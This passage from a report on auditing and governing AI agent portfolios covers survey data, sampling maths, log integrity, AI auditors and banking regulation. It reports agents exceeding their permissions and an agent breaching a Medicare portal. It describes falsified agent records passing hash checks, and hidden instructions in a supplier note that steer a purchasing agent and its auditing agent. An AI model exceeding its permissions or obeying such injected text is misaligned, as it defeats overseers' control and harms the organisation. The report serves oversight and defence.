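| Ordered something | 16% |
| Other | 4% |
| Never performed an unintended action | 20% |

The 80% is everyone who didn't choose "never", including anyone who reported only that an agent had used the internet, a milder problem than revealing a password. At most 26% can have chosen only that answer, so at least 54% reported something else.

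The wording became stronger in later accounts of the result. Respondents chose "unintended systems", but SailPoint's text calls these "unauthorized systems", and its conclusion says that agents at 80% of organisations performed unauthorised actions. An unintended action can be authorised, for example when an agent uses an overly broad permission that someone approved. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, refers to "unexpected behaviors" at 80% of companies using agents.

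That last description may also have the wrong denominator. In the same survey, 82% said their company used agents, and it is unclear from the published results whether the others answered the question about scope. Nearly half of respondents said that their company couldn't audit all the data its agents accessed or that they didn't know whether it could. Some of them may have guessed when answering the scope question, which had no "don't know" option.

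The Cloud Security Alliance gives different figures. In its survey, 53% of organisations said that agents exceed their permissions occasionally or sometimes, and 8% said that agents never do. Its post doesn't account for the remaining 39%, and gives neither the number of respondents nor the exact question. It also reports that 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year, but an agent can cause an incident without exceeding its permissions.

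Both surveys suggest that the problem is common, but they rely on what staff remember or believe. An organisation that compares its own baselines, settings and logs will have more useful figures after one quarter, namely the share of its agents with at least one unauthorised expansion and the number whose records were too poor to tell.

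## Testing the findings by audit

The people who run the quarterly comparison also choose which records to export, how to match changes to approvals, and which differences to dismiss. If they report six unauthorised expansions, the board can't tell from their report whether the true number is six or 20. An auditor checks the number by gathering separate evidence about the register, the ratings and the comparisons.

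### What an auditor needs before starting

The auditor should not depend on the people whose work she tests. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, which AI components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even an audit by a regulator's own auditor would therefore get 0 if it relied on an agent's account of what it had done.

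A second team in the same reporting line scores 1 for control, and an outside firm paid by the company scores 2. The scale has no separate level for an internal audit department that reports to the board rather than management, although that difference matters in practice. Ghanem and Al-Bander also acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the levels against one another, so a 2 for control may not be equivalent to a 2 for evidence.

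The auditor also needs a statement precise enough to test. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), it must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our refund agent is under control" specifies none of these. The retailer could instead test: "From July to September, the refund agent paid nothing above €50 without approval, as its approved baseline requires, according to the payment service's records." The verdict can be supported, contradicted or undecidable, and the third option stops a missing log from counting as a pass.

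Professional guidance on auditing agents is still general. ISACA, a professional body for information-systems auditors, said in 2024 that there was no single standard method for auditing AI. In February 2026 it announced a new edition of its IT audit framework, with added guidance on auditing AI and on audit teams that use AI. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) encouraged auditors in a June webinar, *Agentic AI* (2026), to start thinking about agents even if their plans for the year did not include them. The methods below therefore adapt established audit practice to agents.

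### Design and operation

A control can fail because it was badly designed or because it stopped working as designed. The retailer's control on injury complaints had a design fault because it relied on the agent to label them. An auditor can find this fault by following one complaint through the process and asking what happens if the agent omits the label.

To test whether a control worked all quarter, the auditor needs evidence from the whole quarter. The €50 refund limit was well designed, but it stopped working when an engineer raised it to €200. If staff restored the limit on 28 September and the auditor tried a €60 refund on 30 September, the payment service would hold the refund, and the test would not reveal that the control had failed earlier in the quarter.

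The evidence an auditor needs depends on the control. An automatic limit works the same way until somebody changes it, so one test payment and a complete history of changes may be enough. A team leader's checks vary with her workload, so the auditor has to examine a sample from different days and hours. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from the UK's Financial Reporting Council, explains that auditors often sample when testing controls because checking every occurrence is impractical.

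### How many agents to sample

The sample size depends on how common expansions are and how much risk of missing them the organisation accepts. If a share p of agents has an unauthorised expansion, a randomly chosen agent has none with probability 1 − p. In a large portfolio, the chance that all n agents in a sample have none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one expansion:

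n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

In a small portfolio, each agent examined leaves noticeably fewer to choose from, so the auditor uses the exact formula for sampling without replacement. If K of N agents have expanded, the chance that a random sample of n agents misses them all is C(N − K, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b agents from a.

| Portfolio | Agents with an expansion | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
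|---|---|---|
| Large | 5% | 59 |
| Large | 1% | 299 |
| 200 agents | 10 | 51 |
| 200 agents | 1 | 190 |

The last row shows that random sampling can easily miss a rare expansion. If only one of the 200 agents has expanded, a sample of 59 has a 29.5% chance (59/200) of including it. That chance may be acceptable for an agent that formats spreadsheets but not for one that could cause severe harm.

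The auditor should therefore examine all of the most dangerous agents and sample the rest. In the invented company whose portfolio grew to 210 agents, 30 agents are at level A4 and another 12 could cause severe harm at lower levels. The auditor examines all 42. If eight of the other 168 have expanded, a random sample of 52 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one. She examines 94 agents in total, fewer than half the portfolio.

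A clean sample doesn't prove that no agent's autonomy has expanded. If the auditor examines 59 agents from a large portfolio and finds no expansions, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the agents have expanded autonomy. If she finds three, the estimated rate is about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 14%. She needs a larger sample to estimate the rate than to detect a problem.

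The formula also assumes that she recognises every expansion she examines. If she notices only 80% of them, an expansion rate of 5% gives her a 4% chance of finding one in each agent she examines, so she needs to examine 74 agents instead of 59.

The PCAOB, the US regulator of company audits, distinguishes two mistakes in such tests: trusting a control too much and trusting it too little. Too much trust can leave the refund agent's €200 limit in place for another quarter, while too little wastes auditors' time.

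The auditor should also pick some agents from cloud bills, network logs and suppliers' consoles and check that the register lists them, because sampling from the register can't reveal agents missing from it. Checking register entries against the live systems finds entries for agents that no longer exist.

### Sorting real alerts from false ones

Random sampling is a poor way to find individual unauthorised changes to permissions and settings, because they are rare. Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 changes in a quarter, 50 of them unauthorised. A random sample of 59 changes has about a 3% chance of including at least one of the 50. The auditor would need to sample nearly 6,000 changes to raise that chance to 95%.

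Organisations instead use software that checks every change and raises alerts. If the software catches 95% of unauthorised changes and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces:

real alerts: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5

false alerts: 99,950 × 0.01 = 999.5

Staff receive about 1,047 alerts, of which about 48 are real. Checking them at ten minutes each takes about 175 hours, more than 95% of which is spent on authorised changes. Staff who see so many false alerts may start dismissing real ones.

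| Set-up | Alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,047 | 48 | 4.5% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,049 | 50 | 4.7% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 147 | 48 | 32% |
| First set-up, after removing 95,000 changes that match an approval | 97 | 48 | 49% |

Reducing false alerts cuts the workload a great deal, while catching more unauthorised changes barely affects it. Removing changes with a valid approval before the software looks at the rest also helps a great deal, but approvals must be matched to changes as strictly as in the quarterly comparison. Otherwise, an approval for one agent could cover a change to another.

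Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend always reporting the false-alarm rate beside the detection rate, because a tool can catch every problem by flagging everything. The auditor should also re-examine a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed.

### Re-performance

In re-performance, the auditor repeats part of the reviewers' work from the original sources without using their answer. To rebuild the list of the refund agent's permissions, she starts with its accounts. She takes its group memberships from the identity system, its limit from the payment service, and its available actions from each tool server. She adds whatever it inherits or can reach through other accounts, then compares the result with the reviewers' list. She can also re-perform the ratings by having someone rate a sample of agents without seeing the original levels.

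Suppose an auditor discovers that the refund agent belongs to a group that can edit customers' addresses. The reviewers missed this because their export listed only permissions granted directly to the agent. The same export may have omitted inherited permissions for every agent in the portfolio, so the reviewers should correct it and repeat all the comparisons that used it.

An auditor who uses the same export as the reviewers will repeat its errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company whose software read only the first 8,388,608 bytes of a web page. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because their readings might be incomplete, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly that limit. Protecting the partial copies against tampering would not have made them complete. An export that stops after 1,000 permissions creates the same problem.

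Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the collection finished, what population it covers, and what it leaves out and why. If a permissions export lacks this information, the auditor can draw conclusions only about the permissions it contains.

### Planted changes

Re-performance can show that the reviewers missed something. Planted changes measure how often the organisation's detection misses things. They test the software and the comparison, whereas the planted errors described earlier test the people who approve agents' actions. The auditor can run the test in four steps:

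1. Obtain written permission from an executive outside the monitoring team, and keep a sealed list of every planted change.
2. Make harmless but unauthorised changes to real agents, such as giving one access to an empty folder or raising a limit from €50 to €51.
3. Record which changes the monitoring software or the quarterly comparison finds, and how long each takes.
4. Reverse every change and confirm that the old setting is back.

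Suppose the auditor plants 40 changes and the organisation finds 34, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%. If the comparison also found 17 genuine expansions, the best estimate of the true number is 20 (17 / 0.85), with a range of roughly 18 to 24. The estimate assumes that genuine expansions are as easy to find as planted ones. The range also doesn't account for random variation in the number of genuine expansions found.

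Comparing results by type of change can point to the cause of missed changes. If the organisation found all 20 added permissions but only 14 of 20 raised limits, its software may compare lists of tools without comparing their limits.

Zhao proposes a similar test for the audit method itself. Researchers would create known violations, then delete log entries or whole logs and see whether auditors still reach the right verdict. If an auditor correctly says that the remaining evidence is insufficient to decide, that would count as a success. Nobody has yet run this test on Zhao's method.

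### Logs an auditor can trust

All these tests depend on logs. An auditor can rely on a log if it is complete, the agent's own account does not write it, nobody can alter it unnoticed, and the organisation keeps it long enough.

A complete log records every consequential action in enough detail to judge it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends linking each action to the original request, the permission and policy that applied, the tool call, the data involved, the time, and any check or escalation. An auditor also needs the versions of the model and the policy. The log should contain no more personal data than necessary.

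Logs are often protected against alteration by a hash chain, in which each entry includes a code calculated from the previous one. Anyone who later edits an entry breaks the chain. But the chain can't reveal whether the software failed to record an event or recorded it falsely.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this with a programming agent. They made the software around the model write false records of 28 runs, leaving out one of the model's replies in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check.

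Gaps in the records also occur when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, rejects any reply from its model that contains several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, Dai and colleagues found that tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs, although each record looked complete.

They found these gaps with a second log, written by separate software that the agent couldn't control. It recorded all messages to and from the model, every program started and every file changed. A simple program then compared the two logs in both directions. In the strictest test, with the rules fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In an earlier test it had wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records. That number fell to one only after the researchers added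 exceptions based partly on those records, so an organisation should measure false alarms on records it did not use to tune its rules.

The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and took place in the researchers' own test environment, so months of business records may be harder to check. A second log protects against the agent only if the people running the agent can't rewrite that log. In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, which matched their own log exactly.

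Most organisations would have to add a second log themselves. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. A language model assessed the source code for this, and a model from another vendor also found no such record. For the refund agent, the payment service's own records can serve as the second log.

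Zhao uses an invented company to show how an auditor can combine logs from several systems. The company says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its written policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the file before the agent sends an email with an attachment. An approval server records the approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

| Email | Evidence | Verdict on the email |
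|---|---|---|
| First | The agent's log, the approval server and the gateway all agree | Follows the policy |
| Second | A user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log holds no approval | Breaks the policy |
| Third | The agent's log names no approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| Fourth | The gateway delivered it from an account that others may use, and the agent's signed log doesn't mention it | Undecidable |

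The second email alone contradicts the company's claim. Supporting the claim would require evidence that the logs cover every email in the period and that every email followed the policy. In the second case, the agent's own software recorded the click, so the click couldn't replace an approval on the server. In the fourth case, the shared account hides who sent the email.

The organisation should keep logs until the auditor has finished, and longer if a problem may surface late. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened, by which time logs kept for only 30 days would have been deleted. *Governance Cadence*, a February 2026 guide for financial firms, recommends keeping the minutes of quarterly agent reviews for seven years and the history of policy changes for ten. Those periods apply to governance documents, but detailed action logs may contain personal data that the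 organisation has to delete sooner.

From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and Ghanem and Al-Bander add that it doesn't require protection against tampering.

### AI tools as auditors

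An AI tool can read far more logs than a person, but it may miss the same things as the agent it audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the chance that both miss a fault:

P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here a and b are the chances that the agent and the auditor miss a fault, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If ρ is 0.39, both miss about 4.5%, so the auditor overlooks nearly half of the faults the agent missed. If ρ is 1, the auditor finds none of the faults the agent missed.

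The value of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who measured how often nine language models from seven families made the same mistakes. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Because of the shared errors, the nine models provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones:

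9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. With that correlation, adding more models could never provide the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other models, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Checking permissions is a different task, so the figures may not carry over, but a company shouldn't treat agreement between several AI auditors as strong confirmation.

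An auditing agent can also be misled by the same input as the agent it checks. In an example from Ghanem and Al-Bander, hidden instructions in a supplier's note make a purchasing agent ignore a suspicious invoice, and a second agent built on the same family of models may obey them too. In their model, an internal audit team that uses such an agent and ordinary provider logs finds and reports only 5.9% of the missed faults of this kind. They chose the inputs to this calculation themselves, and other plausible inputs give between 2.0% and 15.7%. The figure shows how damaging shared errors could be, but it doesn't measure how well real audits perform.

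Dai and colleagues measured how well AI models and people notice altered records. They changed one detail in each of 115 records, such as turning a failed test into a passed one. The changes were subtle enough that a strong model couldn't reliably pick out the altered copy when it saw both versions.

| Reader | Altered records identified | Clean records wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
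| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |

The people did no better than the models, so replacing an AI auditor with a person wouldn't solve the problem. The simple comparison program found 109 of 115 alterations in another set of records because it had a second log to compare them with. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words.

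An auditor can still use AI to search billions of log entries for unusual runs, summarise long ones and suggest which agents to examine. For checks with a definite answer, such as whether a limit matches its approved baseline, she should use an ordinary program that gives the same result every time. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that whoever signs the audit opinion be a named person with the authority to withhold it.

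The organisation should also test its AI auditor with planted changes and report how many the auditor finds and how many false alarms it raises. Audit firms may not routinely test their tools this way. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a Financial Reporting Council review of the six largest UK firms, which found that none formally monitored how its automated tools affected the quality of its audits.

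## What the quarterly review decides, and whether quarterly is often enough

After an auditor tests the findings, a committee has to decide what the agents may do next quarter. The examples below use the invented company whose portfolio grew from 200 to 210 agents. Its V, the number of consequential actions that agents take without prior approval, has reached 150,000 a quarter, above the limit of 100,000.

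### Six possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the profile | Every measure is within its limit and the audit supports the figures | Nothing, but a named person signs and dates the profile |
| Lower an agent's level | The agent makes costly mistakes, or nobody can supervise it properly | The agent's settings and its approved baseline |
| Withdraw unused permissions | The agent hasn't used them for a year, or nobody approved them | Accounts, tools and limits |
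| Retire an agent | It has no owner or no users, or it duplicates another agent | Accounts, passwords, scheduled tasks and links from other agents |
| Halt upgrades | The portfolio has reached a limit | No agent gets more autonomy until the total falls |
| Raise a limit | Staying within it costs more than the harm it prevents | The limit, for a fixed period and with written reasons |

Acceptance should cover only what the profile contains. If 12 agents have no usable logs, the committee can accept the rest of the profile and give the owners of those 12 a month to supply records or switch the agents off.

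Lowering an agent's level takes reviewers' time. Each of the company's A4 agents takes 5,000 actions a quarter without approval. If people had to approve all of them at two minutes each, one agent would need 167 hours of checking a quarter, or nearly 13 hours a week. Lowering ten agents would require about five more reviewers, each reviewing for 25 hours a week. A lower spending limit or a shorter list of tasks may reduce the risk with less work for reviewers.

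Before retiring an agent, staff should suspend it for two weeks to find out whether any person or other agent depends on it. They can then close its accounts and stop any agents it started, but should keep its logs for the auditor. A halt on upgrades should still allow changes that reduce autonomy or fix a fault. A department that urgently needs an upgrade could offer to reduce autonomy elsewhere by the same amount.

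Companies may often make these decisions only after something has gone wrong. IT-Online reports a Gartner forecast that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents. IT-Online doesn't give the method behind the forecast. The 40% is a share of enterprises, so a company that demoted one agent out of hundreds would count.

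### Setting limits from tolerable loss and reviewers' time

A limit on V can start from the loss that the board is willing to accept:

limit on V = tolerable loss / (share of actions that are wrong × average loss per wrong action)

Suppose the board accepts an expected loss of €50,000 a quarter from agents' everyday mistakes. If one in 1,000 actions taken without approval is wrong, and each mistake costs €500 on average, the limit is 50,000 / (0.001 × 500) = 100,000 such actions a quarter. At the current rate of 150,000 a quarter, the expected loss is €75,000.

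The limit depends heavily on the error rate, which the company may not know well. If staff examined 3,000 unapproved actions and found three mistakes, the estimate would be 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval would extend to about 0.29%. At that rate the limit would be only about 34,000. The company should check a larger sample before it relies on a limit of 100,000.

Rare but very large losses need a separate limit, because a single action could cost more than all the others combined. One approach is to add up the worst losses that agents could cause together through a shared flaw. Suppose the company's three A4 agents that could cause severe harm run on the same base model, and each could lose €1.2 million before anyone stopped it. Together they could lose €3.6 million. If the board accepts at most €3 million from a single cause, halving one agent's spending ceiling would bring the total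 down to that limit. Moving one agent to another model would help less than it might seem, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Reviewers' time sets a third limit. At a planned load of 80%, the ten reviewers from the earlier example can properly check 78,000 requests in a 13-week quarter. Every consequential action either goes to a reviewer first or counts towards V, so the agents can take at most 178,000 consequential actions a quarter within the limits on V and reviewers' time. If they take 150,000 without approval and send another 117,000 to reviewers, for a total of 267,000, the company has to hire reviewers, give the agents less to do or reconsider a limit.

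Mistakes that reviewers miss also count towards the tolerable loss. If reviewers catch 70% of mistakes, and requests contain mistakes at the same rate as other actions, the missed mistakes among the 78,000 approved actions would cost about €11,700 a quarter. A board that wants its €50,000 tolerable loss to include these mistakes would have to reduce the limit on V to about 76,600.

### When to raise a limit

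The company could bring V back to 100,000 by having people approve another 50,000 actions. That would take 1,667 hours a quarter and cost about €100,000 at €60 an hour. Without approval, the same 50,000 actions would cause an expected loss of €25,000, or about €73,000 at the pessimistic error rate. On these figures, the checks would cost more than the mistakes they could prevent, so the board would have a good reason to raise the limit.

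This reasoning applies only to small mistakes that happen independently. It does not support giving more autonomy to the three agents that could each lose €1.2 million. It also leaves out losses to other people, such as the time a customer spends correcting a wrong bill.

The written reasons for raising the limit should include the expected benefit, the error rate and the size of the sample behind it, who would bear the losses, and when the higher limit ends. The department that benefits shouldn't make the decision alone. If the board raises the limit every quarter because the agents have exceeded it again, the limit no longer restrains them.

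### Approvals that expire

At the retailer, the engineer who raised the refund agent's limit for the December rush could have set the change to expire on 10 January. The limit would then have returned to €50 even though he forgot about it.

Expiry works best when software enforces it. If nobody with the authority renews an agent's authorisation by the expiry date, the software moves the agent to a safer setting, usually one in which a person must approve every action in advance. Switching the agent off could do more harm than this. The refund agent's authorisation, for example, ends on 31 December, when many customers are returning presents, and even the safer setting would send staff about 45 more requests a day. Owners should get a warning a month before the expiry date.

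The length of an approval can depend on the risk. Suppose the company renews approvals quarterly for the 42 agents that are at A4 or could cause severe harm, and yearly for the other 168. If it spreads the yearly renewals evenly, it has 84 renewals a quarter, but if all the yearly approvals end on 31 December, it has 210 in the last quarter and little time to read each one.

Owners may also renew everything out of habit. To make that harder, the organisation can require them to state on the renewal form how often the agent used each permission, what mistakes it made and what has changed since the last approval. If an owner can't answer, the approval should lapse.

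### One page for the board

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's internal reports may include important uses of AI and their owners, significant changes, exceptions to controls, incidents, compensation for customers, concentrations, and the results of audits and tests.

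The table turns this list into one page about combined autonomy. The figures are invented, and some come from examples in earlier sections.

| Item | This quarter | Limit or last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 210, including 12 without usable logs | 200 last quarter |
| Unapproved consequential actions | At least 150,000 a quarter at the current rate | Limit of 100,000 |
| Expected loss from these actions | €75,000, possibly as much as €219,000 | Limit of €50,000 |
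| Worst loss from one shared flaw | €3.6 million, from three agents | Limit of €3 million |
| Reviewers' load | 120% | Limit of 80% |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught | 42 of 60 (70%) | Minimum of 80% |
| Unauthorised expansions | 17 found, probably about 20 in total | 11 found last quarter |
| Incidents | Two, with compensation for 31 customers | One last quarter |

Below the table, management asks for specific decisions. It might propose raising the limit on V to 150,000 until 31 March, halving one agent's spending ceiling, and hiring five reviewers. The page should also name the owners of the three agents that could cause severe harm.

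The page leaves out two common figures: the average autonomy level, because it barely moved while V tripled, and the number of reviews completed, because it measures only activity. The estimates and ranges should stay, because a board that sees only "17 expansions" may assume that the company found every one.

### Whether 91 days is too long

Critics can object that agents change too fast for a quarterly review. Suppose expansions of autonomy begin at random times and a review every 91 days catches all of them. An expansion then lasts 45.5 days on average before a review catches it, and an agent working around the clock at 200 actions an hour would take more than 218,000 actions in that time. OpenAI took longer, 54 days, to document its agent's breach of the Medicare portal.

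If each review has a chance q of catching an expansion, the average is:

average duration = interval × (1/q − 1/2)

On average, an expansion of autonomy lasts half a review interval before the first review, plus a full interval for each review that misses it. The table gives the average duration in days.

| Time between reviews | Catches all | Catches 85% | Catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 days | 45.5 | 62 | 136.5 |
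| One-third of a quarter | 15 | 21 | 45.5 |
| 7 days | 3.5 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

On average, expansions last no less time under a monthly review that catches half of them than under a quarterly one that catches them all, so a company gains nothing by reviewing three times as often if the reviews become that much more superficial. Some expansions also last longer than the average. When each quarterly review catches half, a quarter of the expansions last more than 182 days.

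The formula may also be too optimistic. It assumes that the next review is as likely to find an expansion missed last quarter as any other expansion. If the permissions export always leaves out inherited access, for example, every review will miss the same expansions, however often the company holds reviews.

The objection is therefore correct about single events. The OCC's examiners have similar advice about testing. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that a check at one point in time may not be enough when models, prompts or suppliers' products change.

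Automatic controls can act much sooner. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists several from the OCC's framework, including rate limits, kill switches, and circuit breakers, which halt an agent when it crosses a threshold. Such limits restrict the damage even when nobody notices the problem. With its €3,000 daily ceiling, the refund agent can pay out at most €273,000 between quarterly reviews.

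Alerts don't work as well for accumulation. When 20 agents move to A4 with proper approval, no single event looks wrong, yet V triples. Somebody has to decide whether the total is acceptable, using evidence about losses, benefits and reviewers' work. Some of this evidence takes time to collect. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors in a month, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%. If they catch 42 of 60 over a quarter, the interval narrows to between 57% and 80%.

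Even so, the company shouldn't wait until the end of the quarter to add up V. If it spreads the 20 upgrades evenly, the portfolio's rate reaches the limit about halfway through the quarter, and a company that checks only on the last day would discover the excess about 45 days late. Software can keep a running total, refuse any upgrade that would exceed the limit, and compare every agent's settings with the approved baseline each day. The quarterly meeting can then focus on whether the limits are still right and which agents are worth the risk.

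### Events that should bring a review forward

Some changes should prompt a review before the next scheduled one. The list draws on the OCC's framework and lawyers' advice to banks, and adds triggers devised for this kind of review.

- An agent gets a new purpose or different users. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests that a use approved for internal research may need another review before customers encounter it.
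- An agent acts outside its approved purpose, even if the result looks reasonable. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC would let examiners treat this as a control failure.
- A supplier adds an agent or switches the underlying model. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that this can happen under a contract signed before the product had such features.
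- A base model that many agents share changes or shows a serious flaw.
- V reaches 80% of its limit, or rises by more than a quarter in a month.
- Reviewers' load exceeds its limit for two weeks in a row, or they catch too few planted errors.
- A search finds a group of unregistered agents, or the owner of several agents leaves.
- An agent causes severe harm or nearly does.

An early review can be narrow. If a supplier changes one helpdesk feature, reviewers need to check only that feature and the agents that exchange work with it. But they should reassess the whole portfolio if a shared model has a flaw or the limit on V is breached. The committee should record how often each trigger leads to a change, because staff will start to ignore a trigger that goes off every week without leading to one.

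### What the rules require, and of whom

US banking guidance clearly supports a portfolio view of model risk, but it doesn't apply that view to AI agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, describes assessing model risk "both individually and in aggregate" as sound practice. Aggregate risk includes risk that arises when models depend on one another or rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management.

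The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

When the three federal banking agencies issued the guidance in April 2026, they promised to request information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the guidance, said they would do this "in the near future". The request was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies did not appear to have published it by the end of November. One of the three, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), has issued a separate request about its examinations of banks' IT. FedScoop's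 *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that this request does mention agentic AI.

The OCC's framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), covers agents. Published on 4 November, it advises examiners without creating duties for banks. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and doesn't require banks to set a separate risk appetite (a stated amount of risk they are willing to take). The OCC also says that it is "not inferring any requirement to aggregate SI risk", where SI stands for super intelligence.

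A reasonable argument for this position is that a wrong payment by an agent is already an operational loss, so a bank that counted it again as an AI loss could overstate its total risk. But if a bank divides its agents among credit, compliance and operations, each team may see a small increase and nobody may notice that V has tripled. A bank could avoid both problems by recording the losses in its existing categories and reporting V separately.

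Singapore's framework is also voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they bought from someone else.

The table compares these texts with four others that affect many organisations.

| Text | Whom it concerns | Status | What it provides on review |
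|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Mainly large US banks | Guidance | Aggregate assessment of models, excluding agents |
| OCC framework | Examiners of US national banks | Guidance | Review matched to risk, with no duty to aggregate |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents in Singapore | Voluntary | Procedures for reviewing changes |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems | Binding law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Human oversight and monitoring of each system |
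| PCI DSS, the payment-card security standard | Organisations that handle card data | Binding through contracts | Access reviews at least every six months for people's accounts |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | Organisations that adopt it | Voluntary, with optional certification | Internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals |
| AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute | Any organisation | Voluntary | Periodic review, as often as the organisation decides |

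Among these texts, only the EU AI Act and the payment-card standard create binding duties of this kind, and neither requires a quarterly review of a whole agent portfolio. The EU duties apply from the earlier date to particular high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and from the later date to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays small refunds would usually fall outside both groups.

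The payment-card standard has the most definite interval, six months, but an agent that runs under its own account would probably count as software, and for software accounts the organisation sets the interval itself and has to justify it with a risk analysis. A quarterly review would usually satisfy the six-month rule too, provided it covers the same accounts and keeps the evidence the standard requires.

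Examiners may still ask for much of what a portfolio review produces. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that US regulators ask banks what limits they place on agents, who approves and monitors their actions, whether the bank can audit their decisions, and how it can shut the agents down. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, state examiners may ask for a bank's software inventory and records of recent changes even if the bank claims to use no AI.

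### Evidence that governance improves outcomes

No published experiment appears to have compared organisations that review their agent portfolios with organisations that don't. In a narrower experiment, Johnson and Naimi (2026, *When Agent Governance Helps*) added a governance procedure of about 5,200 characters to the instructions of an otherwise unchanged agent. The agent worked through simulated healthcare cases, using up to 87 tools, and a fixed set of checks determined whether it had completed each case correctly.

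The results depended on the model and the type of case. The types included prior authorisation, in which a clinic asks an insurer to approve a treatment, and utilisation management, in which the insurer decides whether the treatment is justified.

| Model | Type of case | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prior authorisation | 6 of 25 correct | 10 of 25 correct |
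| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Kimi 2.7-code | Prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prior authorisation | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Utilisation management | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |

The procedure made Gemini's work in utilisation management clearly worse, lowering its average score by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller open model from Alibaba also did slightly worse with the full procedure, completing one case of 20 instead of two. When Johnson and Naimi replaced the procedure with a single sentence telling the model to confirm that each change had been saved, the model completed four.

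A more specific text helped most. Johnson and Naimi gave Opus 4.8 a description of what a finished case should contain, based on the case's own policy and published standards. With this description, the model completed 17 of 25 prior authorisations (68%) on a single attempt. The 84% figure, which is often given more prominence, comes from choosing among five attempts.

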